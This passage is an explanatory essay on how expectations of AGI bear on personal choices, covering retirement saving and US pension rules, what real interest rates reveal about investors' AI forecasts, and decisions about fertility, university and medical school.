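The rule is a reasonable first guess. It suggests too little saving for someone who would be destitute without savings or who particularly fears poverty, and slightly too much for someone with a good state pension. The post's author admits that his own early calculations pointed to saving somewhat more. One commenter elsewhere thought that anyone with serious doubts about a singularity should save almost as much as if they had never heard of AI, but the model supports that only for people who are very averse to being poor in old age.

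The last row matters most for the debate about AGI. The figure for p should be the chance that her savings will be useful, whether or not transformative AI has arrived. The rule assumes that AI's arrival makes savings useless, but in a disruptive outcome they may be all she has. If her savings would be her only income in every future she survived, only the risk of catastrophe would justify saving less. With a 15% chance of catastrophe, she should still save 92% of the normal amount.

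In this model, high returns after AGI don't change that answer. A tenfold return makes each saved dollar buy ten times as much, but it also leaves her ten times richer, so an extra purchase is worth a tenth as much to her. The two effects cancel exactly. With a universal income they would no longer cancel, because she would have something to live on even if she had saved nothing.

The rule also uses the wrong date. A person who retires at 65 may need money until she is 95, and transformative AI might arrive when she is 75. Her chance of living in an ordinary world at 65 therefore overstates how much of her retirement she will spend in one. But her savings are also a reserve, and she may want the money well before 65 to get through a year without work or to leave a bad job.

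Saving can also lower the income a person needs. Someone who gets used to living on 80% of her pay can manage on less if her pay falls.

### What difference do pension rules make?

In the United States, an employee can pay up to $24,500 into a 401(k), the standard workplace pension, and up to $7,500 into an individual retirement account (IRA) in 2026, according to the IRS's *401(k) limit increases to $24,500 for 2026, IRA limit increases to $7,500* (2025). The 401(k) limit rises to $25,500 in 2027, while the IRA limit stays the same, according to Scripps News' *Saving for retirement?*. Employer contributions don't count towards the employee's 401(k) limit, but combined employee and employer contributions are limited to $72,000 in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *2027 Cost-of-Living Adjustments for Retirement Plans* (2026).

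Many employers add money when an employee contributes to a retirement account. Suppose an employee's income tax rate is 22% and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar she contributes. If she takes $1,000 of her salary as pay, she keeps $780. If she puts it into a traditional 401(k) instead, she pays no income tax on it yet and has $1,500 in the account. If she then withdraws the money early, income tax and the 10% penalty leave her with $1,020, which is 31% more than if she had taken the pay, even with no investment growth.

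Without the employer's money, she would be left with $680, 13% less than if she had taken the money as pay. In this example, the employer has to add about 15 cents per dollar she contributes for an early withdrawal to break even.

A person who expects AGI within five years should still usually contribute enough to get a generous employer match, provided she can withdraw the money by then and keep the employer's share. Some plans don't allow withdrawals until an employee leaves the company, and some employers take back part of their contribution if she leaves within a few years. She could also die before she withdraws anything. If she values money equally now and when she withdraws it, a 50% match is worth taking when she has at least a 76% chance of being alive and able to use the money.

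In the two-period model with no other income, a match on every dollar wouldn't change how much of her own money she should save, for the same reason that high returns don't. The match does matter if she also has a state pension. With a 40% chance of an ordinary world, a 50% match would raise what she should save in the third row of the table from 14.3% to 19% of her wealth.

For savings beyond the match, the type of account matters more. In one online comparison, $100,000 of salary was invested, doubled in value, and then grew another 30% before its owner needed $152,000 early. The comparison assumed a 24% income tax rate and a 15% tax on investment gains.

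- In a traditional 401(k), she moves the money into a Roth IRA once it has doubled, pays the income tax then, and waits five years. She can withdraw the $152,000 without a penalty and has $46,000 left.
- In an ordinary investment account, she has about $30,000 left. The comparison said $19,000, but it taxed everything she sold instead of only the gain.
- In a Roth 401(k), where she pays income tax at the start, she has about $6,000 left, because an early withdrawal of the growth brings income tax and a penalty.

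The traditional account does best here only because she moved the money five years before she needed it. Someone who expects a sudden change may not get that much warning. The Roth account does worst because most of the money is growth, which is tax-free only if she waits until 59½. People who invest heavily in AI companies and expect to spend the gains soon should be wary of putting everything in a Roth account.

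Pension accounts also have an advantage if AGI proves disruptive. American law protects much of the money in them from creditors in bankruptcy, and officials often don't count it when deciding whether someone is poor enough for help. For smaller emergencies, some employers offer a savings account attached to the pension, which can take up to $2,600 in 2026 and $2,700 in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *On The Up And Up* (2026).

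### Can people stop now and start again later?

RAND researchers are said to have stopped paying into their pensions because they expected nuclear war, and people usually tell the story as a warning. A commenter on the comparison of accounts drew the opposite lesson. He said that nobody telling the story had ever identified a RAND researcher who was poor in old age. In his view, the researchers were clever people with well-paid desk jobs who could start saving again after a decade without nuclear war, in time for decades of strong growth in American share prices. He thought people worried about AI were in a similar position, since the next five to ten years should show whether they were right.

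This reply is fair, but it fits some people much better than others. A well-paid engineer can probably catch up, but a builder whose back gives out at fifty can't. While a researcher who was wrong about nuclear war could go back to a good job, someone who is wrong about an AI catastrophe might still find that AI has replaced her.

Catching up is expensive even for those who keep their jobs. Suppose a woman of thirty plans to save until she is 65 and earns 5% a year after inflation. If she stops for five years, she will have to save 36% more each year to retire with the same amount, and if she stops for ten, 89% more. Many people can afford a short pause while they wait for more evidence, but a long one is close to a decision not to retire at 65. Cutting contributions only to the level that earns the full employer match keeps most of the benefit of waiting and leaves less to make up later.

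### Haven't people always predicted the end of the world?

Another forum post advised people in their twenties to forties to plan only for the next twenty years, because superintelligence would make dollars nearly worthless after that. One commenter replied that people had earlier expected the return of Jesus, nuclear war, space aliens, an alignment of the planets and tiny robots that turn everything into grey goo. He wrote that each generation thinks it is special and that, given the record so far, it would be unwise to bet on that.

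A second commenter asked how he knew the pattern was reliable, since it would be an interesting argument against AI having any impact at all. A third replied that nobody was denying that AI would matter, only that anyone could confidently predict how. This version of the argument is more defensible, because a long list of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a forecast that rules out an ordinary 2050.

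The list of failed predictions is a weaker reason to ignore the forecast altogether. Any past prediction of human extinction must have failed, because otherwise nobody would be here to count it. The predictions on the list also rest on very different evidence. Astrologers had no evidence that a planetary alignment could destroy the Earth, whereas by the 1960s physicists had measured the effects of nuclear warheads and governments had built thousands of them. Replying to a sceptic under his own post, Levin argued that a sensible person in the Cold War wouldn't have dismissed nuclear war because earlier prophets had been wrong about something else.

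Expecting the future to resemble the past can also be a mistake. Germans who saved prudently in banks and government bonds before the First World War assumed that money would keep its value, and they had lost nearly all their savings to inflation by the end of 1923. Those who owned land or factories generally fared better, which is a reason to hold several kinds of asset whatever one thinks about AI.

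The commenter with the list also made a stranger argument. He believes in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Even if AI kills everyone in 99% of the branches, he argued, you will experience only the remaining 1%, and in many of those you will want a pension. But the same reasoning would make seatbelts pointless, since you would never experience the branches in which you died on the road. He also ignored the branches that end early, where people give up holidays for a retirement they don't reach.

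## What do interest rates say about whether investors expect AGI?

People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If enough investors held either expectation, they would lend less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this reasoning to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. If investors think transformative AI is near, long-term rates should be high, whether they expect it to enrich humanity or to kill everyone.

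The argument is about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. A lender who earns 5% over a year while prices rise by 3% can buy about 2% more at the end of it. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with prices. The yield on such a bond is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it is repaid, and it is a fairly direct measure of the real rate.

### The formula

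Economists call the basic relationship the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written as a separate term, it is:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much to spend.
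- g is the yearly growth in what each person consumes.

Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, people expect 2% growth and nobody expects extinction:

1% + 0% + 1 × 2% = 3%

A 2% yearly risk of extinction, which adds up to about 45% over thirty years, raises the rate to 5%:

1% + 2% + 1 × 2% = 5%

If people instead expect 10% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 11%:

1% + 0% + 1 × 10% = 11%

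Chow and colleagues consider a larger change. They define aligned transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. In their example, growth rises from 1% to 30% and the real interest rate rises from 2% to 31%, a level they call unprecedentedly high.

A loan's real interest rate reflects the growth investors expect before the loan is repaid. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) overlooks this when it calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. Someone who lends for one year gets her money back long before a boom in 2035. The 30-year rate, which the same paper puts at 1.6% in May 2023, is much better evidence.

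The least certain number in the formula is γ. Economists usually consider values from about 0.5 to 5. With 1% impatience and 2% growth, that range gives an ordinary real rate between 2% and 11%, so nobody can infer expected growth from a yield alone.

Uncertainty also lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a fuller version of the formula, Chow and colleagues subtract γ²/2 times the variance of growth. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by 0.5 points when γ is 1 and by 2 points when γ is 2. Investors who expect AI to bring a boom on average, but fear that it might ruin them, would therefore push rates up by less than the simple formula suggests.

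### Do rates rise when people expect growth?

Earlier studies often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Many estimated expected inflation from past inflation, a method that can be badly wrong. In September 2023, that method would have put expected American inflation at 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds instead. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the periods overlap heavily, and at the 20-year horizon the American data have only about four starting years. Forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries give broader support, since real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. They also used surprise news about patents to test whether expected growth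 was causing the higher rates, and concluded that it was.

This is reasonable evidence about differences of a few percentage points in expected growth. No country in the data had expected growth of 30%, so the prediction for transformative AI still rests mainly on theory.

In *AGI and the EMH*, a post from earlier in 2023, the same three economists noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They offered two explanations. Investors were either right that transformative AI was unlikely in that period or badly underestimating how soon it would come. The efficient market hypothesis (the EMH of the title) holds that prices already reflect what is known, which favours the first explanation.

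### Would extra money still be valuable?

The formula assumes that people care less about each extra dollar as they grow richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring things no one could buy before, as well as more of what people already buy. For example, a treatment that gives someone another forty healthy years might be worth almost everything she owns. If AI produces enough goods like that, she has good reason to save for them even though she expects to be rich.

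Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. One economist who had worked on the problem replied that new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra money as people get richer, but have not stopped it. He expected the same after an AI boom and thought most investors would expect it too. He agreed that longer lives could be an exception, depending on what they cost.

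People may also care mainly about having more than their neighbours. If so, growth that made everyone ten times richer would leave each person wanting money as much as before, so rates would not rise. Neither objection affects the prediction about extinction, since people would not be alive to benefit from new goods or social rank.

Another objection is that people who expect doom don't respond by spending. One commenter compared them to card players in a losing position, who play as if the next cards will save them because nothing else can. This fairly describes how some people behave, but as a reason to save it has the same flaw as Kaufman's case for hedging, because people who save give up spending that money now, whatever happens later.

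### Are there enough believers to move the market?

Interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows, and in 2023 only a small minority expected AGI soon. If those people own little of the world's wealth, their borrowing would hardly change rates.

Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers need not have thought about AI, as long as investors in financial markets can foresee it. A few large investors who expected higher rates could sell long-term bonds, which would lower the bonds' prices and raise their yields.

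Such bets are risky, though. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 26%, and if the yield falls by one point, the price rises by about 35%. An investor who bet against the bond might have to close her position at a loss, even if she turned out to be right years later. She would also collect her winnings only when she was already rich, or never if AI killed everyone.

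But she does not have to wait for AGI, because she profits as soon as other investors come to share her view. The cost of betting therefore explains a small or slow response better than it explains no response over many years. The small number of believers has also become a weaker explanation since 2023. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites work arguing that big technology companies' current spending on AI implies that they expect fast growth, though with great uncertainty. Even so, one topic of an interview Halperin recorded in March 2026 was why Silicon Valley's expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

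### A race to own AI workers

All this assumes that people who expect AI to bring growth will save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a reason they might save more. If AI does all the work, wages will go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households may control more of it.

In Maresca's model, transformative AI arrives at an unknown date and replaces all human workers at once. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, and each household receives a share of the AI labour according to its wealth on the day AI arrives. In the main case, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. The model assumes no risk of extinction, and all households start with the same wealth and beliefs.

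Maresca ran the model with two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one based on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and the other on Metaculus. The table gives interest rates in the first year, with and without the motive to secure a larger share of AI labour.

| Forecast | Length of loan | Without the motive | With the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
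| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Without the motive, households behave much as Chow and colleagues predict. They expect to be rich later, so they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down its machines and buildings. With the motive, they initially save about 80% of output.

Interest rates rise here, even though more saving usually lowers them. A household with $100 can buy capital, such as machines and buildings, or lend the money to someone else. Only capital counts towards its share of AI labour, so the household will lend only if the interest makes up for the share it gives up. The extra saving lowers what a machine earns in production, but people keep buying machines because owning them also brings a claim on future AI workers. The interest rate is therefore well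 above the return on the machines from production alone.

If a thousand identical households each own a thousandth of the capital and all double their savings to get a larger share, each still owns a thousandth. But a household that stopped saving while the others continued would end up with a smaller share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they could all agree to save less.

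Interest rates rise only a little if wealth has a larger effect on how much AI labour a household gets. Under the Metaculus forecast, the one-year rate is 16.34% if a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, and 18.51% if it gets about 46% more.

Maresca admits that a savings rate of 80% is extreme, and the model exaggerates the race in other ways too. It fixes the amount of AI labour, so one household can gain only at another's expense, whereas real companies could build more data centres. Its households also can't lend money now and buy AI companies' shares just before AGI arrives, as a real investor might hope to do. Real households also differ in how much they can save. A family that spends its whole salary on rent and food can't join the race, so the shares of AI labour might well shift towards people who are already rich.

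Unlike the basic argument, this model predicts that even one-year rates will jump as soon as people expect AGI. Real one-year rates are nowhere near 10%, which suggests that few people are in such a race. The others might not expect AGI soon, or they might expect it but not think that their savings will decide how much AI they control.

### Could AGI lower interest rates instead?

A year later Maresca published a model with the opposite result. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. According to the abstract, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to over 20%.

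The two models differ in what people can buy with their savings. Every household can own capital in the earlier model, but in the later one some people live on their wages and can't buy shares or other risky investments. They fear that AI will take their income, so they save as much as they can by lending, which is their only option. So many people want to lend that borrowers can offer them almost no interest. The economy as a whole is booming, but the safe interest rate depends on these lenders, who expect to become poorer.

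Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". In both, the prospect of AI makes people save more. The effect on interest rates depends on whether they compete to own capital or to hold safe bonds. Many Americans own shares through their pensions, so the second model probably overstates how many people can save only in bonds. But it still shows that a low yield doesn't prove that investors expect slow growth.

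### What happens to yields when a new model comes out?

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, long-term yields should rise if investors learn from these releases that AI is advancing faster than they thought.

Yields fell instead. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and it lasted about six weeks after the release. It seems to have begun 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

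Many other things move bond yields, so the economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the analysis. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result as extreme as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For 30-day windows the probability was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

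They then used Metaculus forecasts to sort the releases into good and bad news about the pace of progress. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the first group. In the shorter windows, chance would produce a result that extreme for this group less than 1% of the time. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result inconclusive. Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern, which is odd if the releases contained important news about AI.

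An earlier version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in the paper's title with "No", because in the simplest model falling yields mean investors have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors do take transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with it.

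The simplest model also gives numbers that seem implausible. To explain the fall in yields, each release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Investors who first expected 2% growth would now expect about 0.5%. If the whole change came from extreme outcomes, investors in 2022 must have put the yearly chance of one at 2.93% or more, which is nearly 60% or more over 30 years.

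Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether changing fears of extinction alone could explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so investors must have revised other expectations too.

### Why might good news lower yields?

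Maresca's second model is one possible explanation, since workers who fear for their wages would buy more safe bonds after an impressive release. Another is that AI makes wealthy shareholders richer, and they save a larger share of their gains.

The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes a third explanation. Faster growth would raise the American government's tax revenue much more than its spending. By official rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Good news about AI therefore makes government debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield on it. This explanation is weakened by the price of insurance against an American default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases. But that price wouldn't necessarily reflect a fear that the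 government will let inflation reduce the value of its debt.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors think closed models will concentrate the gains among a few owners while open models will spread them more widely. The result is only suggestive because there were so few releases.

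### What could a low yield rule out?

Suppose the formula is right, with 1% impatience and γ equal to 1. The 30-year real rate would then be 3% if investors expected neither a boom nor extinction. The table gives the rate if they see some chance of a boom that starts in ten years, with growth of 10% a year, or of extinction within thirty years.

| Chance | 30-year rate if it is a boom | 30-year rate if it is extinction |
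|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most to its owner in the ordinary world, which accounts for nearly all of what she will pay even if it has only an 80% chance. If the boom brought 30% growth instead of 10%, a 20% chance of it would give a rate of 3.7%, the same as a 20% chance of extinction. The bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to her in either the faster boom or extinction, so yields can't show whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

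The yield on 30-year inflation-linked American bonds was 1.6% in May 2023 and around 2.5% for much of 2025. In this model, yields would rise by the same 0.9 points if investors went from ignoring extinction to giving it a chance of about 24%. But government deficits and central banks' decisions can easily move yields that much, and Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell when AI news arrived.

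If the formula is roughly right, a real yield of about 2.5% is therefore good evidence that investors as a group aren't 90% sure of explosive growth or extinction within thirty years. It is weak evidence against their giving those outcomes a 10% or 20% chance. It is also weak evidence of when AI will match educated humans, because investors who expect AGI in 2030 but think it will change the economy slowly have no reason to demand a higher rate.

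## Should expecting AGI change decisions about children and education?

Someone who stops paying into a pension because she expects AGI can start again later, though she will have less saved. Decisions about children are harder to reverse. Nobody can undo becoming a parent, and a woman who waits ten years may no longer be able to have children. Waiting a few years for better evidence about AGI makes little difference to a 24-year-old who wants one child, but it may take away most of the chance for a 38-year-old who wants two. University is easier to postpone, since people do start degrees at forty, but they then have fewer working years in which to earn back the cost.

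### Will fertility medicine improve in time?

Levin advises people not to rush into having children. He thinks the fear of infertility often pushes women to settle for the wrong partner. He expects that having a baby in one's forties will be about as routine in the 2030s as having one in one's thirties is today, so millennials have more time than they assume. Millennials were born between about 1981 and 1996, so the youngest won't turn 40 until 2036, but the oldest are already about 45 and would need new fertility treatments immediately.

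Today's medicine can't do what Levin describes. American clinics report their results to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology. In its recent figures for women using their own eggs, one round of egg collection leads to a baby a little over half the time for women under 35, about a quarter of the time at 38 to 40, and about 4% of the time after 42. The main obstacle is the age of the eggs. When women in their mid-forties use eggs from young donors, roughly half of embryo transfers succeed.

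Habbema and colleagues (2015), in *Realizing a desired family size*, used a computer simulation to work out when couples should start trying for children. For a 90% chance of having two, with IVF if necessary, couples need to start by the time the woman is 31. The chance falls to about 75% if she is 35 when they start and about 50% if she is 39.

Levin's prediction could come true if scientists learned to make eggs from other cells. Japanese researchers did this with mice in 2016, though only a few per cent of the embryos became pups. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard about half the chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the eggs grew to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and all had abnormal chromosomes. The method still needs a donated egg, and the team thought clinical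 trials were at least a decade away.

AGI might solve the laboratory problem much faster, but it couldn't shorten a pregnancy, and doctors would want to see healthy toddlers before offering the treatment widely. The first convincing fertilisation of a human egg in a dish was in 1969, and the first IVF birth came nine years later.

Suppose a woman of 35 who wants two children is deciding whether to wait until she is 39 to start trying. Without new medicine, waiting lowers her chance of having two from 75% to 50%. Suppose also that new medicine, if it arrives in time, would give her a 90% chance whether or not she had waited, because she could still use it if she had tried earlier and failed. Waiting then lowers her overall chance by 25 percentage points multiplied by the chance that the medicine doesn't arrive in time. The reduction is 20 points if she thinks the medicine has a 20% chance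 of arriving in time, and 5 points if she thinks it has an 80% chance.

So Levin is right that expecting better medicine reduces the downside of waiting, but it never makes waiting an advantage. She needs some other reason to wait, and not yet having met the right partner is a good one. Freezing eggs is a possible hedge. A woman who freezes 20 mature eggs at 34 has about a 90% chance of at least one baby from them, compared with 37% if she freezes them at 42, according to a widely used estimate by Goldman and colleagues (2017). Collecting that many can take several rounds, at $10,000 or more each in the United States.

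### Is it wrong to have a child who may die young?

Jurkovic had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now thinks he probably won't. He considers it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. A commenter on his essay replied that he should say he doesn't *want* to raise a family, because he would have more than a 90% chance of succeeding if he tried. The two turned out to disagree mostly about AI. She put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, while he put the overall chance of doom at about two thirds. Another commenter compared her to someone who reassures a man worried about the plague in medieval Norway that his parents had worries too, and only later reveals that she doesn't believe in the plague.

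Even a very pessimistic forecast leaves a good chance of a long childhood. If the risk of a catastrophe is 50% over 20 years, with an equal risk each year, a child born today has an 84% chance of turning five, 71% of turning ten and 54% of turning eighteen. With a 15% risk over 30 years, the chance of turning eighteen is 91%.

The commenter also argued that if a 50% risk were a good reason not to have children, nobody should have had any before industrial times, when about half of all children died before they were 15. That figure is about right. Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, gathered data from many past societies and found that more than a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of children died before adulthood.

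However, the fact that people in the past had children despite the risks doesn't show that they were right to. They had no reliable contraception, and they often needed children to work and to look after them in old age. A couple with six children could also expect about three to survive, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill all six at once. But many of the children who died in the past lived only a few weeks or months, often in pain, while a child who died in an AI catastrophe in 2036 might have had ten happy years. The comparison shows that most people don't regard their ancestors' births as a mistake, but not that parents who could choose should accept the same odds.

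An antinatalist, someone who believes it is wrong to create any human life, objected that earlier parents at least expected their children to grow up and have children of their own. He thought a child who learned that its parents had expected it to die before its first kiss would feel like the victim of a cruel joke. Another commenter answered that he would want his parents to have had him even if they had known he would die at ten. He added that such a child would not be singled out, as a child with cancer is, because everyone else would die at the same time. Even without that unfairness, the child would still lose the remaining years of its life.

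Whether expecting AGI is a reason to delay having children depends largely on whether a short, happy life is good for the person who lives it. Someone who thinks it is can fear a catastrophe and still believe that having a child does the child no wrong. But if parents should never create a life they expect to end early, they have a reason to wait, and that reason gets stronger as the risk rises. Prolonged suffering is a separate concern. One father said that if the world ended tomorrow he would still have loved the two years he had spent with his son, but he made an exception for people who expect AI to cause extreme suffering.

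Parents' own feelings may reasonably settle whether to have children. One commenter dreaded being helpless to protect a newborn from a hostile superintelligence, and thought caring for a child would leave less time to prevent the disaster. Another wanted one more child to love, even in a losing war. Someone else asked Jurkovic why he didn't wait for a good outcome and have children then. That could work for a man of 25 if AGI arrives soon and goes well. But if the world stays much as it is, he may wait until he or his partner is too old.

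### Who leaves university because of AI?

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she worried that AGI might kill her before she graduated. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* relays her account from a 2025 interview with Forbes. Blair now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has no plans to return to MIT.

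The risk of dying before graduation is a weak reason to leave college. If the risk of dying in a catastrophe is steady and adds up to 50% over 20 years, a student with two years left has about a 7% chance of dying that way before she finishes. How she would use those two years matters more. Blair had hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, was disappointed, and found a job where she could do that work.

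Jurkovic, who went to Harvard, gave Forbes a different reason. He argued that if AI will automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at university is a year lost from a short career. This is correct for someone who can get the same job without the degree, but a student who needs a degree to enter her profession gains no extra years in it by leaving.

Evidence from 2026 shows many more students reconsidering their plans than leaving college. EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 39% of more than 5,000 American high-school students surveyed in late 2025 said AI was pushing them to consider alternatives to college, such as an apprenticeship or starting a business. Zhang and Johnson's *AI has students rethinking their majors* reports a Gallup and Lumina Foundation poll in which 16% of people already at college had changed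 their programme of study because of AI. Technology and vocational students were the most likely to have reconsidered, and those in healthcare and natural sciences the least. Changing course usually loses a student much less than leaving, because she can often keep many of her credits.

Students may also have bigger problems than AI. *As AI Changes How Students Approach College, Old Challenges Persist* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that lack of money and poor mental health still hold students back, although most continue to rate their education highly.

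Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks four years is too long for college, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college* (2026). He left Stanford after two years. But he was speaking to technology interns, who already have a way into well-paid work that most students lack.

### What is a degree still worth?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical full-time American worker with a bachelor's degree earned $1,543 a week in 2024, while one with only a high-school diploma earned $930, a difference of about $32,000 a year. Part of this gap would exist without the degree, because people who finish college tend to have had better schooling and richer parents.

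Students who drop out may get none of this benefit. Education Next's *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?* cites an analysis of Washington State students by the research organisation MDRC, which found that those who left without a qualification earned no more than those who had never enrolled. Many of those who left had arrived badly prepared, so the finding is weaker evidence about a strong student who leaves MIT for a job.

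Some evidence suggests that AI is making it harder for graduates to start a career. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours in exposed jobs in Denmark through 2024. Both studies concern AI far weaker than AGI.

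A degree may still be a good choice even if graduates' job prospects worsen, because prospects may worsen for everyone else too. Jobs exposed to AI include customer service, which often requires no degree. Early in 2025, just under 6% of recent American graduates were unemployed, compared with 4% of all workers and roughly 7% of all young workers.

### A four-year degree at 30% and at 70%

Suppose an 18-year-old student thinks there is some chance that graduates will earn no more than anyone else by the time she finishes. Tuition costs $10,000 a year, and she gives up $30,000 a year in take-home pay while she studies. If the wage premium survives, she earns an extra $20,000 a year after tax for 40 years. This is well below the $32,000 gap, to allow for tax and for what she would have earned anyway. Assume also that money counts for 4% less, after inflation, for each year she has to wait for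 it, and that an unfinished degree adds nothing to her pay.

At today's value, the degree costs about $151,000 and the full premium is worth about $338,000. With a 30% chance that the premium disappears, her expected gain is:

0.7 × $338,000 − $151,000 ≈ $86,000

If the chance is 70%, her expected loss is about $49,000. The degree breaks even at 55%. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

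| Situation | Expected gain at 30% | Expected gain at 70% | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $86,000 | −$49,000 | 55% |
| She has already finished two years | $178,000 | $31,000 | 79% |
| The premium disappears five years after graduation instead | $109,000 | $4,000 | 71% |
| She couldn't find a job if she didn't study | $199,000 | $64,000 | 89% |
| Tuition is $40,000 a year | −$27,000 | −$163,000 | 22% |

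A person who is 70% sure that the premium will disappear could therefore sensibly decide not to start a degree, but to finish it if she were already halfway through. Tuition can matter as much as the forecast. At $40,000 a year, the degree loses money even for someone fairly sceptical about AGI, unless it leads to a better-paid job than the example assumes.

The calculation ignores what students enjoy about university. Someone who thinks she may have only five years left might be glad to spend four of them studying philosophy with friends. The calculation also assumes that her choice is permanent. In an account published by Harvard College, a student who put her degree on hold now tells others that they can take leave or defer. A year's leave lets a student try a job in AI and keep her place, though she should first check how leave would affect her scholarship and loans.

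### Is medical school pointless?

In the January 2026 podcast in which he dismissed retirement saving, Musk was asked whether people should avoid medical school. He said that going was "pointless" and that the same applied to "any form of education", NDTV reports, because by 2030 Tesla's Optimus robots working as great surgeons would probably outnumber all the human surgeons on Earth. Fortune (2026) notes that Tesla has already missed ambitious production targets for Optimus. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said the claim "isn't credible", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans*.

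Moneywise contrasts Musk's advice with a projected American shortage of nearly 200,000 doctors by 2037. The projection shows the demand for doctors without AGI, but it can't refute Musk, because robots that could do doctors' work would remove the shortage.

Medicine is nevertheless a riskier choice than most degrees for someone who expects AGI soon. An American who starts medical school in 2027 will finish in 2031 and then train in a hospital for three to seven years, often with around $200,000 of debt. Even if surgical robots arrive five years later than Musk predicts, she might qualify as a surgeon just as they do. But hospitals would have to buy the robots, regulators approve them and patients accept them, and doctors do much besides operate. An applicant who would be miserable in any other job has good reason to go ahead, but one who mainly wants a high income from 2040 onwards should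 be much less confident of getting it.

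## Does expecting AGI justify less effort on climate and other public precautions?

The argument for doing less about climate change because of AI applies the replacement effect to a whole society. It holds that if future AI will solve a problem far more cheaply, people who work on it today are wasting their effort. If a government or company acts on this argument and is wrong, most of the loss falls on other people, whereas a student who wrongly gives up on medical school because of AI bears most of the loss herself.

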